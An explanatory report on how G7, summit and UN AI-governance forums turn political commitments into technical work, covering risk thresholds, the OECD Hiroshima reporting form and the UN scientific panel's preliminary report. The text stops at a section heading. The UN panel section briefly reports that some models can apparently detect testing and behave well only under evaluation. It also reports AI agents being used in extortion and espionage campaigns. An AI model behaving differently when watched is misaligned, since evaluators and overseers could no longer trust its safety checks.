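# How international AI dialogues connect political commitments to technical framework drafting

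## Political commitments, technical frameworks and why forums separate them

International dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) are meetings at which governments, often joined by companies and researchers, discuss how to handle AI across borders. They produce two kinds of text. A political commitment is a statement by leaders, ministers or company heads of what they will do, usually short and not legally binding. A technical framework is a detailed text on how to meet such a commitment, with definitions, tests, thresholds, reporting forms or procedures. The two are usually written by different people on different timetables. Much of a summit's practical effect depends on whether anyone writes the framework and whether anyone in power then uses it.

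*Decoding AI Governance*, a toolkit that the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, describes the arrangement as a stack. Multilateral declarations, which use the most abstract language, are at the top, legislation is in the middle, and industry standards are at the bottom. To describe how texts connect, the toolkit uses "anchor" for a text that gives others their context and "hook" for a text that builds on an anchor.

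### One promise and the details it needs

In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led an appeal by heads of government, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission behind the appeal; three weeks later Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, put the number of countries above 30. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. (An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.)

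Even if every government agreed that developers must test frontier models for dangerous abilities, someone would still have to decide which abilities to test for, which tests to use, what results count as dangerous, and who may see the results.

Company policies on hacking show how much room those decisions leave. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety policies of companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The companies broadly agreed that frontier models can accelerate cyberattacks, but they disagreed about where the danger begins. One of OpenAI's criteria for "High" risk was a model that automates a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Amazon asked whether a person with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model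 to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Magic, a smaller developer, used numerical criteria, including a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find an unknown software flaw. Meta began with outcomes, such as the complete takeover of a fully patched corporate network, and tied that outcome to a model's ability to solve complex hacking exercises at a professional's level. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying any threshold.

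The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's, even if both truthfully report that they test for dangerous abilities. Who sees the results is also unsettled. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text of the Paris Call, the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, which leaves someone to decide which findings are sensitive.

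### The forums

Six kinds of forum do most of this work.

- Leaders' clubs are small groups of governments that meet regularly at the highest level, such as the G7, whose Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for AI developers.
- Open summits bring together a wider and changing set of countries, as at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.
- UN bodies can take in every member state, and all 193 had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
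- Treaty bodies serve the states that have joined a binding agreement.
- Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write specifications through committees of experts, many of them from industry.
- Networks of institutes link the government offices that test AI models.

Leaders' clubs, summits and UN meetings mostly produce commitments, while standards bodies and institutes mostly produce frameworks. This is not a split between governments and companies, because many of these forums are multi-stakeholder (open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments). For example, nine national leaders and the heads of nine companies signed the Paris text.

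In a forum, a mandate is a political body's instruction to carry out technical work, including who will write it, its scope and its deadline. A working group is a body of officials or experts that drafts or assesses on behalf of the larger forum. The receiving body is the political body meant to consider and respond to the result.

### Reasons for dividing the work

The most obvious reason for the separation is expertise. Jackson and colleagues propose deriving a threshold for AI-assisted phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) from a Bayesian network, a model that links the probabilities of many separate events. An analyst has to break the threat into measurable variables, estimate each using evidence from tests and real attacks, and revise the estimates as new evidence arrives. Leaders cannot do that in a short meeting. *Open Problems in Frontier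 AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists developers' safety teams, standards bodies, outside evaluators, researchers and intergovernmental bodies among those best placed to solve the problems it identifies in setting risk criteria. But much of this expertise belongs to staff at the companies under test, and Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on those companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

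AI misuse is also changing quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November of that year, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. An evaluation that measured only how much a model helps a human hacker would have suited the first case far better than the second, less than a year later. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, conclude that only networked, distributed cooperation can respond to change at this pace.

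Separating political commitments from technical frameworks also lets drafters correct the details without reopening the political agreement. By the time Jackson and colleagues made their comparison, Google's safety framework had reached version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2. If governments had written the thresholds from those frameworks into a leaders' declaration, every signatory would have had to consent again to each revision.

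The remaining reason forums separate political commitments from technical frameworks is that agreement is hard to get. The leaders' text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has nine numbered paragraphs, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to it. Every added definition would have given each of those eleven parties something to object to. Long texts are hard to draft even with a single authority in charge. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took several rounds of drafting and difficult trade-offs. A short text allows governments that disagree about the details to sign on the same day, but their signatures then reveal little about which details they would accept.

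### Whether a threshold is a technical matter

Critics of the division answer that some of the supposed details are political decisions, and they usually cite thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. For example, the rule might cover developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. Engineers can measure the quantity, but choosing the value means deciding how much danger other people will have to live with.

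Older industries openly choose how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues give the American aviation figure: a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. No experiment could show that these are the right numbers. Frontier AI developers mostly avoid stating such a number, because they use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Many also measure only "marginal" risk, the extra danger compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. The choice of baseline affects how much risk is accepted, because if each new model need only be about as safe as the last, the total danger can rise without any company exceeding its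 own limit.

Veale and Borgesius raised the objection against the EU's plan to leave much of its AI law to private standards bodies. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they wrote that even "technical" safety standards involve value-laden choices about acceptable risk, and that consumer groups struggle to take part in writing them because they are short of money. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that standards bodies grew out of efforts to coordinate engineers on screw threads, steel rails and telegraph parts, where nobody contested what the public interest was, whereas AI standards involve core human values. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) puts the complaint in perhaps its most practical form, arguing that standards bodies do not legitimately represent society and that the developer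 decides any question they leave open. The hacking thresholds are among the questions left to developers.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see certain models before release, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* presents the order as part of a shift towards treating access to frontier models as a matter of national security rather than open politics.

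Defenders of the division usually reply that politicians keep the final decision, because ministers or legislators can amend or refuse what experts propose. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sensibly holds that the law, rather than standards, should settle how far an AI system may infringe fundamental rights. Similarly, in aviation, a public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

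The reply is sound where a public authority actually sets the level of tolerable risk. It is much weaker where a draft never returns to the people who make the final decision, or where they have no staff able to question it. So the dispute is largely about procedure, especially how technical work gets back to the politicians.

### Sequential and parallel designs

In a sequential design, one track must finish a product before the other acts on it. For example, the UN's scientific panel on AI reports every year, and its next report is to inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Leaders can also make a promise first and have experts supply the content afterwards, as with the common evaluation framework in the Paris Call.

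In a parallel design, one group writes the political text while another writes the technical text, and neither has to use the other's work. Something like this may be happening inside the US government. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate federal office, already has agreements with developers to evaluate models before release. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the access scheme would connect to that testing or run alongside it.

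When the technical work comes first, politicians have finished material to work from, but if the report is late, they must either wait or go ahead without it. Parallel tracks are quicker, and one can survive if the other fails, but the two texts may define "serious incident" differently, with nobody responsible for checking that they match.

Technical work can come out before a political meeting without the two being designed as a sequence. In May 2026, an updated reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process appeared on the margins of a G7 ministerial meeting. The G7 leaders met in June, and Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the leaders' texts.

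### From "adopt" to "note"

When a political body does respond to technical work, its response is often a single uptake verb, the verb a political text uses to respond to a technical one. The list below ranks these verbs from strongest to weakest.

| Verb | What the political body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Makes the text its own | The UN General Assembly, on its definition of "notes" (2001) |
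| Endorse | Approves a text that remains someone else's | Taiwan, on the principles of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative (2026) |
| Welcome | Greets the text with favour but takes on none of its content | The Seoul leaders, on the updated AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies (2024) |
| Acknowledge | Recognises that something exists or matters | The Seoul leaders, on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2024) |
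| Note | Records the text without judging it | The Seoul leaders, on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) |

Of the diplomatic verbs ranked by strength of endorsement, only the lowest, "takes note of" and "notes", have an official definition. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) defines them as neutral terms that "constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly adopted that wording on 7 September 2001 as decision 55/488, according to its record of the decision (2001). The decision does not govern summits outside the UN, and the order of the middle verbs rests on diplomatic habit, so ranking "welcome" above "acknowledge" is only a reasonable reading.

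The verb leaders use to describe a commitment does not determine what happens afterwards. The Seoul leaders only noted the companies' safety commitments, but signatory companies went on to publish the frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compared.

### Four questions

Readers can judge how well a forum connects its political commitments to its technical frameworks by checking who ordered the technical work, who wrote it, who had to respond to it, and by when.

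UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations to member states, but every resolution is a mandate for the UN Secretariat, according to guidelines on UN resolutions from UNITAR, the UN's training institute. A resolution that binds no government can therefore still require Secretariat staff to act. Who drafts a threshold matters because a company, a ministry and a university bring different knowledge and interests to it. A duty to respond requires the receiving body to accept, change or refuse the work, which it could ignore if it were only invited to respond. A deadline lets others see when the work is late.

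In Seoul on 22 May 2024, ministers representing 27 countries and the European Union wrote that they planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready "for consideration" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They did not specify who would write the proposals, beyond a plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia, and they named no body that had to consider them.

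In January 2026, eleven months after the French summit, Jackson and colleagues found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. The gaps in the mandate may not fully explain this. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field without stable scientific consensus, and even a named author could easily have missed the deadline, although ministers could then have asked that author about the delay.

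## How G7 leaders assign drafting to officials and the OECD

In Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) ordered work on AI and specified who was to do it and by when, whereas the ministers who met in Seoul a year later did not say who would draft their thresholds. The G7 work became known as the Hiroshima AI Process. By December 2023, ministers and officials had produced guiding principles, a code of conduct for AI developers and a wider policy framework. In February 2025 the OECD opened a form for companies to report how they apply the code.

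The G7 has no permanent staff. The member holding the presidency, which rotates each year, runs the meetings. For longer drafting jobs, the G7 often turns to the OECD, which has a permanent secretariat in Paris and many more member countries. G7 leaders can instruct their own ministers but not the OECD, so in the Hiroshima communiqué, reproduced in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they "task" ministers to set up the process but only "encourage" the OECD to consider an analysis.

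The table below shows the main instructions. The 2023 wording comes from the communiqué and later G7 statements, and the 2024 wording comes from the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

| Date | Who instructed whom | Words of the instruction | Deadline | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2023 | Leaders to ministers | "establish the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group" | End of 2023 | OECD stocktaking in the summer; ministers' statement on 7 September |
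| 7 September 2023 | Ministers, as their own undertaking | "develop guiding principles and an international code of conduct" | End of 2023 for the wider framework | Principles and code, 30 October |
| 30 October 2023 | Leaders to ministers | "accelerate the process toward developing" the full policy framework | End of 2023 | Framework, 1 December |
| 1 December 2023 | Ministers, as their own undertaking | "develop proposal to introduce monitoring tools and mechanisms" | None | Trento Declaration, 15 March 2024 |
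| After 15 March 2024 | Ministers' working group to the OECD | "identify and develop appropriate mechanisms" to monitor use of the code | Ministers later set the end of 2024 | Pilot in the summer; launch on 7 February 2025 |

### From "discussions" to a code of conduct

In May 2023, the G7 leaders asked only for "discussions on generative AI", which produces text, images and other content, and did not ask for a code of conduct. They said the topics "could include" governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

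The deadline was also ambiguous. In the English text, the end of the year seems to be the deadline for the discussions, but in the Japanese government's provisional translation it is the deadline for ministers to set up the process. The paragraph on AI did not include a duty to report back, although the next paragraph, on data flows, did. For AI, that duty appears only in Japan's summary of the leaders' lunch on 19 May, where they agreed that ministers would report their results within the year.

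The OECD secretariat began the drafting in July and August by compiling a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, using input from the G7 working group. The priority risks included disinformation, threats to privacy and intellectual property, and weak security. The report gave the seven governments a shared list of problems to work from but made no recommendations.

G7 ministers met online on 7 September 2023. In their statement, they called a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and promised to present one to leaders. They also published ten possible principles. Officials had less than eight weeks to turn these into finished texts.

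Officials made several changes between the September list and the final one. The first principle originally concerned safety measures before a system is released, but the final version covers risks across the system's whole life. The draft had developers deploying "mechanisms such as watermarking" so that users could identify AI-generated content, and officials added the qualification "where technically feasible". They also added an eleventh principle on the data that goes into a system, with protections for personal data and intellectual property, subjects that ministers had left open in September. Each of these edits alters what a developer has to do, but none required a head of government's time.

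The G7 leaders responded in a statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. They welcomed the principles and the code, called on developers to commit to the code, and instructed ministers to finish the remaining framework by the end of the year. The code is voluntary and sets out the 11 principles as actions for developers, with more detailed guidance on each. The leaders also promised to review and update both documents "as necessary", but did not name a reviewer or a date.

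G7 ministers delivered the full framework on 1 December 2023. It combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and joint projects. The main new text extended the principles from developers to everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. The ministers' statement also contained a work plan for Italy's upcoming presidency, and the promise to monitor the code came from that plan.

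In 2023 the G7 did rather well on the four questions. Leaders ordered the work, ministers and officials wrote the texts with the OECD's help, and leaders responded within about five months. The timing probably helped, because every deadline fell at the end of December, when Japan's presidency also ended, and the Japanese government had an interest in finishing by then.

The verbs ministers use for a document do not strictly rank their support for it. In September they both "endorse" the OECD report, as an item to present to leaders, and "welcome" it a few paragraphs later. By December they "acknowledge" it as an input and endorse the framework that contains it. The change of verb seems unlikely to mean that they thought less of the report.

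Later accounts also tend to use stronger verbs for the leaders' response. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), by the Japanese academics Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, says the leaders endorsed the principles and code. The leaders had only welcomed them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, says the leaders acknowledged the full framework on 6 December, while *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, says they endorsed it.

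### Building a way to monitor the code

In December 2023, G7 ministers wanted tools to help developers "stay accountable". At a meeting in Trento in March 2024, they asked for tools to monitor how organisations apply the G7's code "on a voluntary basis", according to the text quoted in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. The G7 Digital and Tech Working Group, made up of officials from the member governments, then gave the job to the OECD. Drafting was well under way by June, when the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to a reporting framework at their Apulia summit.

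The working group oversaw a first draft, which the OECD prepared with contributions from outside experts. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 members of a task force that informed the work. Fourteen are companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Japanese firms NEC and NTT. The other three are the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

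The OECD tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, although the ministers' statement, as quoted by CAIDP, gives the start date as 19 July. Twenty organisations from ten countries gave feedback, including developers of advanced systems, global technology companies, start-ups, universities, research institutions and firms that audit AI. Five of the countries were outside the G7: Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisations took part from France or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency.

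The pilot tested whether organisations could use the form. It could not show whether their answers were true or would help a regulator or a customer. The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September, and ministers discussed them at Cernobbio on 15 October. The OECD still had to shorten the text, build an online version, propose a brand for participating organisations, and compare the form with existing ones to avoid duplication.

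Ministers resolved to complete the framework by the end of 2024, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. The five-week delay was short for international drafting.

### What the form asks and who has filled it in

The first version has 39 questions in seven sections. They cover:

- how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its information
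- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it tells users that content comes from AI
- what research it funds on safety
- what it does to spread the benefits of AI

Respondents can write as much or as little as they like, and can describe a single model or the whole company.

The OECD does not assess the substance of the reports that organisations submit. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The secretariat verifies that each organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that the links work. The OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate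 information or acted contrary to its own report, but the secretariat does not look for such cases, so somebody else would have to find them.

By early May 2025 the OECD had published 19 reports. It had published 24 by late November, according to Bogen and colleagues, and CAIDP counted 25 on 4 May 2026, a year after the first batch. Japanese organisations had submitted nine of the first 24 reports and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two apiece, and the other four came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. France, Italy and the United Kingdom were the only G7 members with no reporting organisations in November.

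The first 19 organizations included several of the developers the code was written for, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and Mistral AI, which had both served on the task force, were not among them.

Bogen and colleagues, who work at or with the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who knew the process. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details about particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two developers' tests may therefore find that one report describes a model and the other describes a committee.

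The bigger problem is that the answers lack detail. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without describing what it does. Most respondents did not clearly separate measures in place from those they were planning or trying out. They described safety evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but rarely gave results such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues judged most answers high-level and hard to verify. They also found that some of the largest developers, which have the most staff to write a detailed report, gave less detail and referred readers to documents on their own websites.

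Companies nonetheless found the exercise useful. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, most of whom had drafted the answers. Some wanted to show international bodies or regulators that they were responsible, and others wrote for business customers who were deciding whether to buy. Many said that answering had made their departments coordinate. The interviews cover only organisations that chose to report and agreed to be interviewed, and seven of the 11 were Japanese, so they provide little evidence about why other developers did not report.

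### Developers as co-authors

One objection to the task force's make-up is that developers helped design the form on which they report. In its *G7 reporting framework*, the OECD describes its work as "informed by leading AI developers". A company that helps write the questions could steer them towards policies it already has and away from results it would rather keep private. The finished form has the weaknesses one would expect from such influence. Companies report whether they have procedures, and the form includes no check on whether their answers are true.

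According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, governments, universities, civil society and research institutions helped to develop the form alongside companies. Government officials made up the working group that oversaw the draft, and the companies had no formal power to approve it. There is also a practical case for involving companies, because officials who have never run a safety team could easily write questions that no safety team can answer.

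It is hard to determine how much influence the companies had, because the OECD lists the task-force members but not what each one proposed. Fewer than half of the 17 had submitted a report by the time of Bogen and colleagues' review, which would be surprising if the companies had obtained exactly the form they wanted. But a company that had helped to keep the form voluntary would lose nothing by not submitting a report.

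A meeting in Tokyo in June 2025 provides better evidence of what companies want. Ema and colleagues showed interviewees, officials and academics a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly. The academics concluded that crude rankings could drive organisations away, and that outside audits might work better under a separate scheme. That worry is reasonable for a voluntary form, but it also means organisations can limit how closely outsiders compare them by threatening, even tacitly, to stop reporting.

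Bogen and colleagues recommend more structured questions, more numbers and clear labels showing which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one author had left for Amazon Web Services by the time the review appeared. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings, and the review is critical enough of the large developers to make that believable.

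### The revision of May 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form at an event alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, after piloting it with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD's announcement of version 2.0 (2026), the form now distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and connects to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The pilot version took about three to four hours to complete.

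Companies had told the OECD that they did not know whether to reply as developers or as users of AI, and the new division by role should make the form easier to complete. But the rules for the version 2.0 pilot still prevented the secretariat from assessing the substance of reports, so the revision does little to make the answers easier to trust.

It also changes who the form is mainly for. The 2023 code addressed organisations developing the most advanced systems. The OECD now wants to reach "beyond large model developers", according to its press release (2026), and particularly to attract small and medium-sized firms. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, about twice as many as had reported under the first version. Many are French, including the advertising company Criteo and the Paris transport operator RATP. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the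 list, but Anthropic, Google and Meta are not. The missing companies have not necessarily refused, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, and those listed have so far only pledged to report. Still, reports from 50 smaller firms would reveal less about the risks the leaders had in mind in 2023 than full answers from the few companies that build frontier models.

Political support for the Hiroshima process has grown faster than reporting under it. The Friends Group, a circle of governments that support the Hiroshima principles, had 66 members by March 2026. Reporting is the main tool developers have for showing compliance with the principles, but a country's membership does not automatically allow its companies to report. Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rules excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

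### Silence at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the OECD launched the new form. Euronews (2026) reported that AI was a major topic, and the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. But Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that calls for safety by design and for AI systems suited to a user's age. They also discussed incident sharing, which the fourth action in the Hiroshima code already covers.

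The omission alone proves little. Failing to mention a programme does not cancel it, and a set of declarations on chosen subjects may leave less room than a long communiqué for reaffirming old work. The ministers' programme that spring also included the process, though only as a minor item.

The Hiroshima AI Process has become less prominent in G7 leaders' statements since 2023. That year, leaders gave orders with deadlines. In 2024 they reaffirmed a commitment that officials were already carrying out. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they mentioned the process in an annex to their statement on AI and prosperity, where they planned to "leverage the outcomes" of Hiroshima to build trust in a programme for spreading the use of AI. A year later they did not mention it.

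The decline came even though leaders wrote more on AI and digital subjects in 2025 than at any earlier summit. According to a count in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, they wrote 2,157 words on these subjects, or 43 per cent of their text. Their interest had moved towards adoption. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance*, written before Évian, describes a wider turn from multilateral safety frameworks to national AI plans.

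The survival of the reporting framework is arguably a success of delegation. Leaders hand work to a permanent secretariat so that it continues after they turn to other matters, and the Hiroshima process has now lasted through the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies and into the French one. Ministers have also kept some control over the work. At Montréal in December 2025, they asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP.

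But the link this process provides between political commitments and technical work has weakened. The instructions published in 2024 cover developing and finalizing the form. They do not require ministers or leaders to consider what the companies report or to respond by a set date. Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers would benefit from knowing whether policymakers use the reports. The new attention to small firms matches the G7's recent interest in adoption, so officials have not simply set their own priorities. But the monitoring work began with the question of whether developers of the most advanced systems follow the code. That question has become less central, and no leaders' text records a decision to drop it.

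That judgement could change if governments began to act on the reports. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments consider a good report when they buy AI systems or fund projects. Public buyers would then have a reason to read the answers closely, and suppliers would risk losing business if they gave vague ones.

### The executives' offer and the question of enforcement

At the Évian lunch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, considers the companies' offer self-serving because they gain from having one set of rules in every market. He still recommends that leaders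 accept it, provided that governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

The Hiroshima code is a good test of Wheeler's argument, though Wheeler does not discuss it. The G7 already had a common text for developers, and companies had helped build the system for reporting on it. The Hiroshima process meets Wheeler's first condition fairly well, since governments ran it and some outside groups took part. It fails the second completely. Wheeler writes that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard", and the Hiroshima reporting form is voluntary and unverified. In June 2025 CAIDP, which belongs to the community of organisations supporting the process, praised the first reports but similarly urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.

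Enforcement would also change what the drafters could agree on. Companies accepted broad questions partly because a poor answer carried no penalty, and governments could welcome the code in October 2023 without changing any law. Wheeler's models include the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write rules against money laundering. Those rules have force because markets shun countries that fail to comply. The Hiroshima code has no comparable pressure behind it, and the G7 cannot fine a developer. Each member would have to enforce the code through its own regulators or legislature, and the seven governments would have to argue over details that the voluntary text let them leave vague.

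## How scientific assessments reach governments without making policy

Scientific panels judge the evidence they collect but usually leave governments to decide what to do about it. The UN General Assembly requires this of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Unlike these panels, the OECD publishes companies' reports on the Hiroshima code without judging their substance.

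A finding is policy-relevant if it bears on a decision governments face, and becomes prescriptive if it includes a recommendation about what they should decide. For example, the panel can report that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, but the rule bars it from telling governments to require independent tests.

### What the General Assembly ordered

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, a resolution adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, sets out the panel's mandate, which excludes military uses of AI. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which they must present at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting created by the same resolution.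 They may also set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and publish thematic briefs. The co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures current. Negotiators disagreed about how strict to make this duty. One draft resolution from June 2025 only "encourages" disclosure (United Nations, 2025), while another circulated that month "requires" it (United Nations, 2025), and the Assembly adopted the stricter wording.

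Governments decide who sits on the panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in autumn 2025. Minkara of the UN's Washington office records that Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them and the General Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The choice was political to some extent. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia.

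Governments have much less say over what the panel writes, and that was contentious. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an "AI Advisory Council" would review the annual report before its final release. The resolution includes no such council. It also has no rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the panel had to write its own rules.

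### Writing the preliminary report

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026, four months before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. It elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They explained their methods to the Assembly on 19 June, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

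Members chose seven themes, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and governance, and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from all seven groups formed an editorial team that met weekly to settle urgent questions and keep the chapters consistent.

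In Madrid, the members also discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion stalled the report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or have their disagreement stated at the end. No member could veto the majority's view. According to Bengio, no member chose to dissent.

The result was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July. The UN had promised the "inaugural annual report" for that month in its FAQ, but the first comprehensive report is now due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement. The panel met its deadline by delivering less, which seems sensible given how late the Assembly appointed it. But governments had only five days to read the report before the Dialogue began, and South Korea had specifically asked to see it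 in advance.

### Findings that bear on governance

Much of the report is about how little outsiders can check. Companies largely design the tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Some leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but no standard evaluation or outside verification supports those thresholds. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aviation, where independent assessment is routine.

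Testing is also becoming harder. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and some models can apparently detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass a safety check and still be dangerous in use. The panel found that methods for assessing AI agents are underdeveloped.

The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics. It found that they are fragmented and concentrated in companies, and that whether they work is seldom measured. Few countries are in a position to fix this. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The report cites a UN trade body's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

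This leaves governments with what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma": they can act now without solid evidence, or wait for it and risk acting too late. The panel could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, whether gains on single tasks add up to growth across an economy, or how far AI would help someone create a pandemic.

A minister can learn from these findings where current arrangements are weak. They are not a technical framework, because someone else would still have to write the tests a regulator could run and the thresholds a legislature could adopt.

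### Why the co-chairs declined to recommend policy

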